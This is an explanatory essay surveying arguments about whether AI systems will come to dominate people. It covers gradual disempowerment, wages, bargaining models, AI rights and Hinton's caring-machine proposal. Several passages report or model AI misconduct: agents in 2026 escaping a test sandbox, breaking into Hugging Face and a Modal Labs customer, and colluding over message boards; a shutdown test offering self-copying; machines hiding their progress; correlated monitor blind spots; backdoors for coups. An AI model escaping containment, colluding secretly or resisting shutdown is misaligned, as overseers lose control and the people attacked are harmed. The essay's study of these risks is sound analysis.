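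Competition would also favour some AI systems over others. Natural selection requires variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, since companies adapt them to different uses, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever succeeds. He expects the winners to be "selfish", meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, and may earn more for its owner. If he is right, it would not be enough for only some developers to build considerate systems.

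But people also choose which systems survive, so the outcome depends on what people reward. They have bred dogs to be friendly, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts the choices of developers, consumers and regulators among the pressures on AI. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) with groups of 20 AI agents that did arithmetic with five-digit numbers over 25 rounds. The agents used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

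In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. They came to write about half as much, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Nobody had told the agents the rules, so they could not have planned for them. The second market is artificial, because real customers would soon stop paying for wrong answers. The experiment shows that selection can ruin a quality that nobody pays for, although in the first market it served the customer well. It does not show that selection produces machines that gain power over people.

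Butler hoped that machines would be kind to people because the machines needed them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when that would work. An AI system that helps people uses resources it could have spent on copying itself, so it should lose out to systems that don't help. But systems that share software and hardware can all fail at once, and people may then choose which to restore. If people restore the helpful ones first, helpfulness can spread because helpful systems are more likely to recover from such failures.

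This protection fails if people cannot tell which systems are helpful, or if the systems learn to restore themselves. People may also stop checking, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to keep people alive. The model cannot be used to estimate how likely any of this is, but it makes Butler's hope more precise. Machines that need people in general have no reason to treat them well unless people reward the machines that do.

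### Wang's warning against a "handover"

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X on 22 November 2026 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He criticised people in the industry who think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to make it safe. He thinks a future in which people have more control over their lives is possible, but probably only if the whole industry leaves its "default path". Like Kulveit and colleagues, he believes safety research alone will not be enough, though his reasons differ somewhat from theirs. He found it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improved itself without limits or was 1,000 times smarter than they are.

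The next day, he added that this path was not inevitable. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, had called on all AI companies to use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That might delay a sudden loss of control, but it would do little about a gradual one, which would happen because AI companies served their customers well. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, agreed with the post's main point but noticed that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene, an omission that is unsurprising if Hendrycks is right about competition.

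### Would people still find work?

Many economists doubt that machines will leave people without work. Smith points out in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that wages rose enormously while machines took over farming and manufacturing. The main theoretical objection is comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still find work because the better worker's time is scarce.

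Suppose an AI system can check ten leases in an hour and a person can check one. The AI could instead spend the hour designing aircraft parts worth $500. Checking one lease would take the AI six minutes, in which it could do $50 worth of design work. Hiring the person to check leases therefore makes sense at any wage below $50 an hour, even though the AI is ten times as fast.

Now suppose that companies build so many computers that an hour of the AI's time is worth only $5, so six minutes cost 50 cents. The principle still holds, and the person may still find work, but nobody will pay more than about 50 cents an hour for it, or $20 for a 40-hour week. *On comparative advantage and AGI* illustrates this with horses, which people still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or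 a living wage. Some people would earn more than the machine's price because their customers want a human, as many people want a human priest or footballer, but those customers would need an income too.

Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result in *We Won't be Missed*, which models an economy where computers can do all valuable work. In the model, wages settle at the value of the computing power it would take to replace the worker, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is fairly hopeful about jobs. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work may never be automated, because computing power will have more important uses.

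Labour's share of income can shrink to almost nothing without anyone becoming poorer. If total wages stay at $60 billion while an economy grows from $100 billion to $6,000 billion, labour's share falls from 60% to 1%. A general strike would have stopped most of the original economy. In Restrepo's model, where people's output is eventually just added to that of the machines, a strike in the larger economy would reduce output by only about 1%. Workers could therefore keep their jobs and still lose most of their bargaining power.

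Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic about wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he guesses about a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what people need to live, and a two in three chance that they will within 100 years. He does not predict that people would starve, because they could live on dividends, state support or charity.

### Would property and votes last?

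People could own the machines, tax them or vote on how to use them. Retired people already live roughly this way, keeping their savings, pensions and votes after they stop working. But they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and who staff the courts and the police. If nobody's work were necessary, everyone would be in the position of retired people at once, and machines might be enforcing the law.

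Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered in 2018 whether competition from machines might leave people too weak to preserve their property rights. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not keep a group in power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich for generations afterwards, so the example supports the claim about power more than the one about property rights.

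Voting may not protect people's power either. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which robots become legal persons and people become a minority of the electorate. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes letting AI agents act through a kind of corporation, responds to such worries by saying that the safeguards will have to be political. It also says that it is a hard economic question where the gains from automation will go. Political safeguards would have to be in place while politicians still needed people's votes.

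The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic, even about a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. In his example, the machine wants zinc that people own. If people can punish theft severely enough, it will buy the zinc. If they cannot, but can move to a rival AI's territory, it will limit what it takes so that they stay. A machine with no rivals would still leave people something if it were patient, because people it had ruined would produce nothing for it to take later. Even a machine with no long-term interest in people might have to pay them in advance, because they could otherwise refuse to produce more than they need to survive. People do worse in each successive case, but the worst outcome occurs only if they can neither punish nor escape the machine and it is also short-sighted.

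Apart from the threat of punishment, these protections depend on people producing something the machine wants. Someone whose work is worth 50 cents an hour produces $1,000 worth of work in a 2,000-hour year. If a machine could earn more than that from the land and energy that keep the person alive, patience would not stop it from taking that land and energy. Thompson's argument therefore works best while human labour is still valuable, which it no longer is under gradual disempowerment.

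### How this differs from a seizure

People could lose power in this way even if no AI system were misaligned. Each system could follow its owner's instructions faithfully, and all of them together could still leave people with little influence as institutions competed without anyone in control. Better training would therefore not be enough to prevent the loss, and a test for deceptive AI systems would not detect the problem. The outcome might not count as domination in Christiano's sense, which requires machines that pursue goals of their own.

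No single moment would mark the loss either. Carlsmith expected increasingly severe failures to alarm governments into acting, but a gradual loss might bring mostly good news, such as faster growth, less crime and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track AI's share of GDP, its share of major corporate decisions, and how complex laws are becoming. Nobody yet knows what level of any of these would be dangerous.

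A misaligned system could also seize power much more easily in a society that had already handed its army and economy to machines. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of power. They suggest limiting what AI systems may own or decide and taxing the income those systems generate, but a country that did this while others did not would give up some of the economic benefits of AI. States whose people had the least say might then have the most powerful economies.

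## The case that people stay in charge

Optimists disagree about what would keep people in charge. Some think a machine would have no wish to rule unless somebody gave it one. Others doubt that intelligence alone would bring it power, or expect so many rival systems that none could get far ahead. Someone who finds one of these arguments weak can still accept another. But the arguments address different pessimists. The first would ease Christiano's worry, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who never assumed that machines would be ambitious.

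### Why would a machine want to rule?

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors rise in their groups and reproduce. But they argued that intelligence is only the ability to acquire knowledge and use it to pursue a goal, and doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. In their view, AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection.

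LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador suggest that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent. The examples show that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance, but they don't show which aims a machine will pick up in training.

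The psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same argument in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018). Jets fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to carry off cattle. Pinker thinks people who expect clever machines to seize power mistake a feature of one species for a feature of intelligence. In an earlier piece for Edge, he called this projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the machines. A designed system could just as well resemble the shmoos of an American comic strip, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

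In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry applies the argument to today's chatbots. He says a chatbot that seems to deceive someone only appears to do so, just as one that declares its love only appears to be in love. He sees no self-interest behind the behaviour, because no process of copying and selection has made the system's own survival matter. That conclusion is less certain if Hendrycks is right that companies will copy successful systems and drop the rest. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, selection changed how agents behaved even though none was trying to survive.

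Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has said of AI systems that "they want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes the test behind this remark. Researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then showed it a company email saying that the company no longer wanted to promote renewable energy and was therefore shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. LeCun could fairly point out that people had supplied the goal, the threat and the escape route. But Hinton's explanation requires only an agent that can set itself subgoals and realises that it must survive to reach its goal, not one with a survival instinct. Pessimists generally reply in the same way that a machine could seek power without any wish to rule, because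 survival and power would help it with almost any goal. Thorstad disputes this reply, which is examined in the section on whether capable machines would seek power over people.

### LeCun's fixed objectives

LeCun also proposes a way to make machines safe by design. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that plans using a learned "world model", which predicts the outcome of each possible series of actions. A separate cost module scores each predicted outcome, and the system carries out the series with the lowest cost. Designers hard-wire one part of this module, the intrinsic cost, so that learning cannot alter it. Another part learns to estimate future intrinsic cost.

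Designers can then add guardrails as further penalties. A household robot might face a heavy penalty for moving its arm quickly while it holds a knife near a person. If every plan that breaks this rule scores worse than standing still, the robot will not choose one, however clever it becomes. This would remove part of the difficulty that worries MIRI, because people would write down the system's aims instead of leaving them to training.

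The robot still has to learn to recognise a knife and a person, and to predict where its arm will go. A hard-wired objective is therefore only as reliable as the learned predictions that feed into it. The designers also have to choose the right objectives. Wiener's bottle factory had a fixed objective, and pursuing it bankrupted the owner. The leading AI systems of 2026 work differently, so their record is not evidence for or against the proposal.

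Pinker thinks that stories about AIs given badly chosen goals are self-refuting. In one, people tell an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town. Pinker objects that this could happen only if engineers were brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The machine would also have to be able to rewire brains but unable to work out what its instructions meant. He considers understanding what a speaker intends to be part of intelligence.

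This answers the fear that a machine would misunderstand people well, but it does not address Soares's fear of a machine that understands its instructions and has other aims. Pinker's own argument allows for such a machine, since he insists that intelligence does not supply goals, and wanting to do what people meant is also a goal. His 2018 reassurance that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab is also out of date, because in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents took over the computers that were running their evaluation. The agents showed no sign of aiming to rule anyone, so the incident does not refute his main argument.

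### Why intelligence might not bring power

Pinker also argues that a machine with a will to power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated with it. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that designs a faster chip in an instant but then has to manufacture it. Manufacturing takes factories, energy and materials from around the world, and thinking quickly does not make any of these available sooner. Pinker adds that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, one subject at a time. Pessimists accept that such bottlenecks exist, but *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) points out that nothing guarantees the bottlenecks will stop AI close to the human level.

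In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, not because he could outwit everyone else. A person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, but Patel cites Garett Jones's finding that a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well it does. National IQ figures are often unreliable, and rich countries also have better schools, so the finding needs caution. If it is right, it is not very comforting, because the billions of cooperating systems that Christiano expects would resemble a country more than a person.

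Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to change most people's work. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs, and they reject the idea that it is a separate species that will decide its own future.

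"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's thinking (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). It focuses instead on capability and power, and defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. It argues that human ability never depended only on biology, because people became powerful by mastering tools, and that AI is another such tool. On this view, a more capable AI system also makes its users more capable, and it gains power of its own only if people give it some.

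### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have decades to decide how much power to hand over. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which has the same title as the essay, Narayanan divides a technology's progress into stages and lists what slows each one.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
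| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Capable systems are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals make simple apps | Users must learn, and some uses are risky |
| Adaptation | Organisations and laws change | Highly personalised software | Firms, laws and customs change slowly |

Electricity is the main historical example for this view. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, factories had gained little from electricity. The gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and reorganised the work. AI has also moved slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades, because each round of learning had to be safe enough for real roads. A hospital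 tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in testing, but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Many people may try a new product but use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That survey is now old, but in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) still found much that fitted the essay, such as American unemployment under 5% and average economic growth. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision.

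Slow change gives people time to notice problems and write rules. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, the essay implies that new laws against catastrophic AI would be premature and directed at the wrong targets. But slow change helps much more against a sudden seizure of power than against the loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could take decades and still leave people with nothing to bargain with.

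### Work as the direction of machines

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to be directing AI: specifying what it should do, checking it and limiting what it can touch. They compare this with the industrial revolution, which also redefined what counted as work. Radiology is one of Narayanan's reasons for doubting that machines will simply replace people. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would clearly do better within five years. Thompson reports that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising a decade later. Narayanan says nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists outperform AI, and wonders whether jobs are more than bundles of tasks.

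People may direct a machine in name only. In an interview discussed in *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, Narayanan describes a future in which chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. The post asks whether "normal" is still the right word for this. Such a future also raises a problem for the claim that people would stay in control. An executive who could overrule the machine, but never had a good reason to, would be like the shopkeeper who can still fire her accountant but no longer knows when she should.

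Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that this is nearly true by definition, since any improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the team. It presents this reply as the most damaging objection to their essay. After Garry Kasparov lost at chess to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013 the human partner had become useless. If the same happened in company management, people would still be on the team but would contribute nothing.

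Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person paired with a chess program can do little better than defer to it. But they argue that chess rewards speed of calculation, while in many other tasks chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, particularly teams using simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

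The critic thinks the evidence is already overturning both predictions, but the examples are too weak to show that. AI had passed the median member of the public at forecasting but still trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%. An AI system also won most of its one-to-one debates in a study of persuasion, but people have little to lose by changing their minds in a debate. AlphaFold is a better example. It raised accuracy in predicting protein shapes from around 40% to around 90%. Before it, people might easily have mistaken the limit of their methods for a limit set by nature.

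### Control without alignment

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor separated their economic argument from their safety argument. A reader can accept that AI will spread slowly and still doubt that people can control it. They said that people can control AI without first giving it the right aims, and that doing so does not look particularly hard. The essay's example of a safeguard is the circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices swing too violently, whatever the aims of the traders or their programs. Regulators added new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part.

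In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also reply to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes explosively fast. Alexander was surprised that the essay hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement. They argued that the main limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in permissions, laws, factories and customers, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI systems achieved recursive self-improvement. The concession matters because Clark puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%, according to Thompson.

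Narayanan and Kapoor's later work continued to examine the gap between what AI can do and how well it works in practice. In February 2026, they presented a paper that measured this gap in AI agents. The same month, they and Justin Curl argued that AI would not automatically make legal services cheaper. One reason, already given in the guide, is that in a field as competitive as law, each side may use its new productivity to fight harder, so the public gains little.

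All of this came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the attack only partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They hold that risks arise mostly when companies deploy AI, not while they develop it, but these agents were still in an internal test when they broke out. The sandbox, a closed environment that failed to contain them, was also the kind of outside limit that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. However, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) records that the agents also got into a customer's account at the cloud company Modal Labs, but not into Modal's core platform. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to cope with accidents in this way, with other safeguards holding when one fails.

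Other observers disagree about how alarming the attack was. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames management. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows a term that is less reassuring than it sounds. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined "normal accident" for accidents that complex, tightly connected systems will produce sooner or later, however careful their operators are. He thought some such technologies, including nuclear power, were not worth the risk. Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the attack as a sign that people are losing control. The institute had rehearsed such an emergency twice in 2025 and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

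### Would the machines keep one another in check?

Another argument for optimism is that AI systems could protect people from other AI systems, so it doesn't require any one system to be harmless or weak. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive through many small improvements, with no single machine suddenly pulling ahead. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), he also expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them. The assistant would block these attempts before its owner saw them, as a spam filter does. Andrew similarly argues that loyal machines could hold off disloyal ones.

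Computer security already works partly in this way, since attackers and defenders can both search the same software for weaknesses. Recorded Future, which sells security services, expects defenders to need their own agents to counter hostile ones, and warns them to guard against their own agents exceeding instructions. Defence is harder in some other fields. A filter can stop a deceptive message, but protecting people from a biological virus may require a vaccine, which a laboratory may need months to develop however good its AI is.

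The argument depends on the systems failing separately. Suppose five AI monitors watch for an attack and each misses one attack in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five miss the same attack only one time in 100,000. Now suppose all five are copies of one model, and half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot. All five then miss about one attack in 20, and adding a hundred more copies would barely help. Monitors from different companies should do better, but companies often use similar data and methods, so their systems may have similar weaknesses.

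The systems might also help one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated secretly through message boards, although their testers had meant to keep them apart. "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" one of them wrote before the breakout, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. These agents came from one company and were working on the same evaluation, so they were unusually likely to cooperate. Systems with different owners and instructions may be better guards, but having many of them helps only if they have a reason to report one another.

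A balance also requires the leading companies' systems to stay close in capability. If a company is three months behind its rival and capability doubles every year, the rival's systems are about 19% more capable. If recursive self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead makes them eight times as capable. LeCun's assistant could then face a far more capable attacker, even though its maker was still only three months behind.

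### The people who control the machines

Several people who doubt that machines will take over are much more worried about what humans will do with AI. According to TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, LeCun considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because people will get all their information through it. If most people get their news and advice through AI assistants, whoever controls the assistants can influence what they believe. They would also control the spam filter that LeCun hopes will protect people.

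Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that people will use AI for terrorism, cyberwar, attacks on democracy and, most commonly, business practices that increase inequality. Narayanan told his audience to worry about unchecked capitalism instead of superintelligence.

Others expect whoever leads in AI to dominate everyone else. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), call this the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect the leader to use AI to do AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing. The leader could then develop weapons or cyberattacks that disable its rivals' defences, including their nuclear forces, with little harm to itself. It could stop every other AI programme by threats or force. Some supporters hope that a group of democracies will win this race and use its position to limit the spread of the technology through diplomacy.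 Amadori and three colleagues work for ControlAI and Conjecture, organisations worried about losing control of AI, but the paper describes the doctrine largely in its supporters' own terms.

The doctrine assumes that the machines obey, which makes it dangerous for everyone who is not giving the orders. Even the winning country might not be safe from its own leaders. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overrides the existing political and military authorities. An engineer could prepare one by hiding a backdoor in the system. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders, but obedient machines would not, so making AI obey would remove the danger of machines acting against orders but increase the danger of a coup.

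Asking whether machines will dominate humans treats all humans as one side. By that measure, a world in which one government commands unbeatable machines is a victory for people, although nearly everyone in it has lost their say in how it is run. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl objects to the framing for a different reason. He argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collectives, and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and less productive. His definition is much broader than the usual one and does not show that a machine could never act against people, but it draws attention to the companies and governments around the machine, and to who runs them.

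The framing also affects policy. Many measures against a machine takeover, such as restricting advanced AI to a few closely guarded laboratories, would give more power to those laboratories and the governments that supervise them. Narayanan opposes such measures for this reason, and because he thinks a society that has kept a technology from spreading will suffer a more sudden shock when it spreads anyway. Releasing powerful models to everyone would make a monopoly harder to maintain, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* warns that it could also let anyone with a computer design a pathogen, which can kill on a large scale even if the AI that designed it never disobeys anyone.

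## Views on which machine supremacy would be shared, harmless or welcome

LeCun, Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, but other writers think people could live well with less control, or with none. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib want people and machines to share power, because they think both sides would gain more from trade than from war. Geoffrey Hinton hopes that machines will look after people. Ray Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge, and Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton see machines as humanity's successors. Several of these writers agree with the pessimists that people could not control very capable machines for long.

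### Peace by bargaining

War destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon therefore asked why states ever fight, since they could agree on the same settlement beforehand and avoid the losses.

Suppose people and machines have to divide 100 units of energy. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but each side uses up 10 units fighting. If the machines have a 20% chance of winning, they would end up with 20 − 10 = 10 units on average, and people with 80 − 10 = 70. Any split that gives the machines between 10 and 30 units is therefore better for both sides than a war.

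In Fearon's general version, side A wins a war with probability *p*, and sides A and B lose *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> by fighting, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer peace if A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. The result assumes that the sides can divide the prize and do not enjoy gambling.

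Suppose they must divide another 100 units next year, when the machines will be much stronger. Whoever wins a war this year keeps everything in both years.

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' chance of winning | 20% | 80% |
| Value to machines of fighting over that year's units | 10 | 70 |
| Value to people of fighting over that year's units | 70 | 10 |
| Machines' share in a peaceful split of that year's units | 10 to 30 | 70 to 90 |

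If people attack now, they have an 80% chance of winning 200 units, which is worth 150 after the cost of fighting. If they make peace, the machines could offer people all 100 of this year's units. But next year the machines would need to leave them only about 10, because fighting would by then get people no more than that. Peace is therefore worth about 110, so people do better by attacking.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the machines 20 units each year, because people would get 160 units in total instead of 150, and the machines 40 instead of 30. But by next year the machines could get 70 by fighting, so they would have little reason to settle for 20. People can foresee this and will not trust the machines' promise, even if it is sincere when made. The machines can foresee it too, which gives them a reason to hide how fast they are improving. Bostrom's treacherous turn could therefore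 start with machines that would have preferred a deal.

Slower progress would make peace possible. If the machines' chance of winning rose only to 30%, fighting next year would still be worth 60 units to people. The machines could then offer them 95 units this year and 60 next year. The total of 155 is better for people than war and leaves the machines with 45. Powell (2006) similarly identifies large, rapid shifts in power as the common feature of several situations in which bargaining breaks down.

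Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects AI to cause this kind of shift because systems improve as companies add data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and recursive self-improvement could speed up progress further. He compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a rival before it became stronger. One of his remedies is to cap increases in AI capability. He adds that an off-switch is unusually hard to bargain over, because accepting one weakens the machine in every later negotiation.

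The two sides could also disagree about who would win. If the machines put their chance at 60% and people put their own at 70%, the machines will demand at least 50 units and people at least 60, but there are only 100 to share. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI because test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, nobody has fought one against machines, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. He also expects many people to assume that machines will always be docile and so see no need to bargain.

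### Rights for machines

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a legal way to avoid conflict between people and AI systems. An AI system is currently its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would support the company. A system that could foresee this would have a reason to resist, which would give people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with invented payoffs, where only the order of the numbers matters.

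| | People attack | People leave machines alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines attack** | 1,000 each | Machines 5,000, people 0 |
| **Machines leave people alone** | Machines 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the machines would not help, since they already expect people to delete them.

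Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would be a fragile way to keep the peace between people and machines. It would transfer value from people to machines without creating any, so people would always be tempted to withdraw it. Whether it works also depends heavily on the exact payoffs. Some version of the right can keep the peace if an attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000, but none can if the attack is worth 3,999, because any right generous enough to satisfy the machines would take too much from people.

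They propose giving machines the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, all of which companies already have. A contract in which people and machines promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But they could make billions of smaller deals, such as trading computing time for a cancer treatment, and both sides would gain from each one. A machine with property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties would begin to deter it.

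Suppose that future trade raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner brings in only 5,000, so neither side gains by doing it. But a side that expects an attack still does better to fight back, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade has removed greed but not fear as a reason to fight. Fearon shows how serious this fear can be with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Even if they expect to be neighbours for a long time, neither can punish a betrayal that kills him. Trade solves this problem only if it makes the betrayal itself unattractive.

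Trade also helps more if it starts early. In the example with 100 units, suppose trade creates another 50 units this year. The machines could offer people 150 units now and 10 next year, which is more than the 150 people expect from war. Gains that arrive only next year would help less, because by then the machines would be strong enough to keep most of them.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to machines that could do enormous damage but could not be sure of winning a conflict with humanity. They accept that a system that could reliably overpower people might need nothing from them and risk nothing by attacking them. They think comparative advantage could keep human work worth buying for longer than most people expect, but that work may be worth only cents an hour, as in the example of the leases. Their proposal therefore looks more useful for getting through a dangerous period than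 for living permanently with superhuman machines.

Some experts worry that giving machines rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights conflict all the time and that legal systems have procedures for settling these conflicts. That is true, but a court may take months to reach a decision, and an escaping agent may need only minutes to copy itself. An emergency power to switch a machine off before its hearing would be faster but would give machines less security.

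*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that machines should own their weights and the computing power they need to exist, as inalienably as people own their bodies. It predicts that machines would respect the agreement partly because it would protect them from other machines. It leaves open how to count agents that can copy themselves. This matters because a machine could acquire more property by copying itself if every copy had a right to its own computing power.

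Salib and Goldstein agree with Christiano on whether machine domination would be bad. They also think present law makes a catastrophic conflict likely. But they believe better law could produce a world where neither side rules the other, a possibility that the question "who will be in charge?" tends to leave out.

### Machines as mothers

Hinton doubts that people can stay in charge of machines much cleverer than themselves. After AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, he said people could not keep control by "just outthinking them so they can't escape" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). The only case he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. Although the baby cannot outwit or overpower her, it can get her out of bed by crying, because she cares about it.

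According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, Hinton wants companies to stop modelling AI on an obedient assistant and instead train machines that care more about people than about themselves. He thinks only caring machines could protect people from rogue ones. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

A machine able to rewrite its own code might delete any maternal instinct its developers had given it. Hinton answered this worry at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026 (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026). He argued that a mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is a good argument, since an agent that cares about something has a reason to go on caring about it.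 But the same reasoning applies to bad aims, so if developers instilled a slightly wrong kind of care, the machine would want to keep that too.

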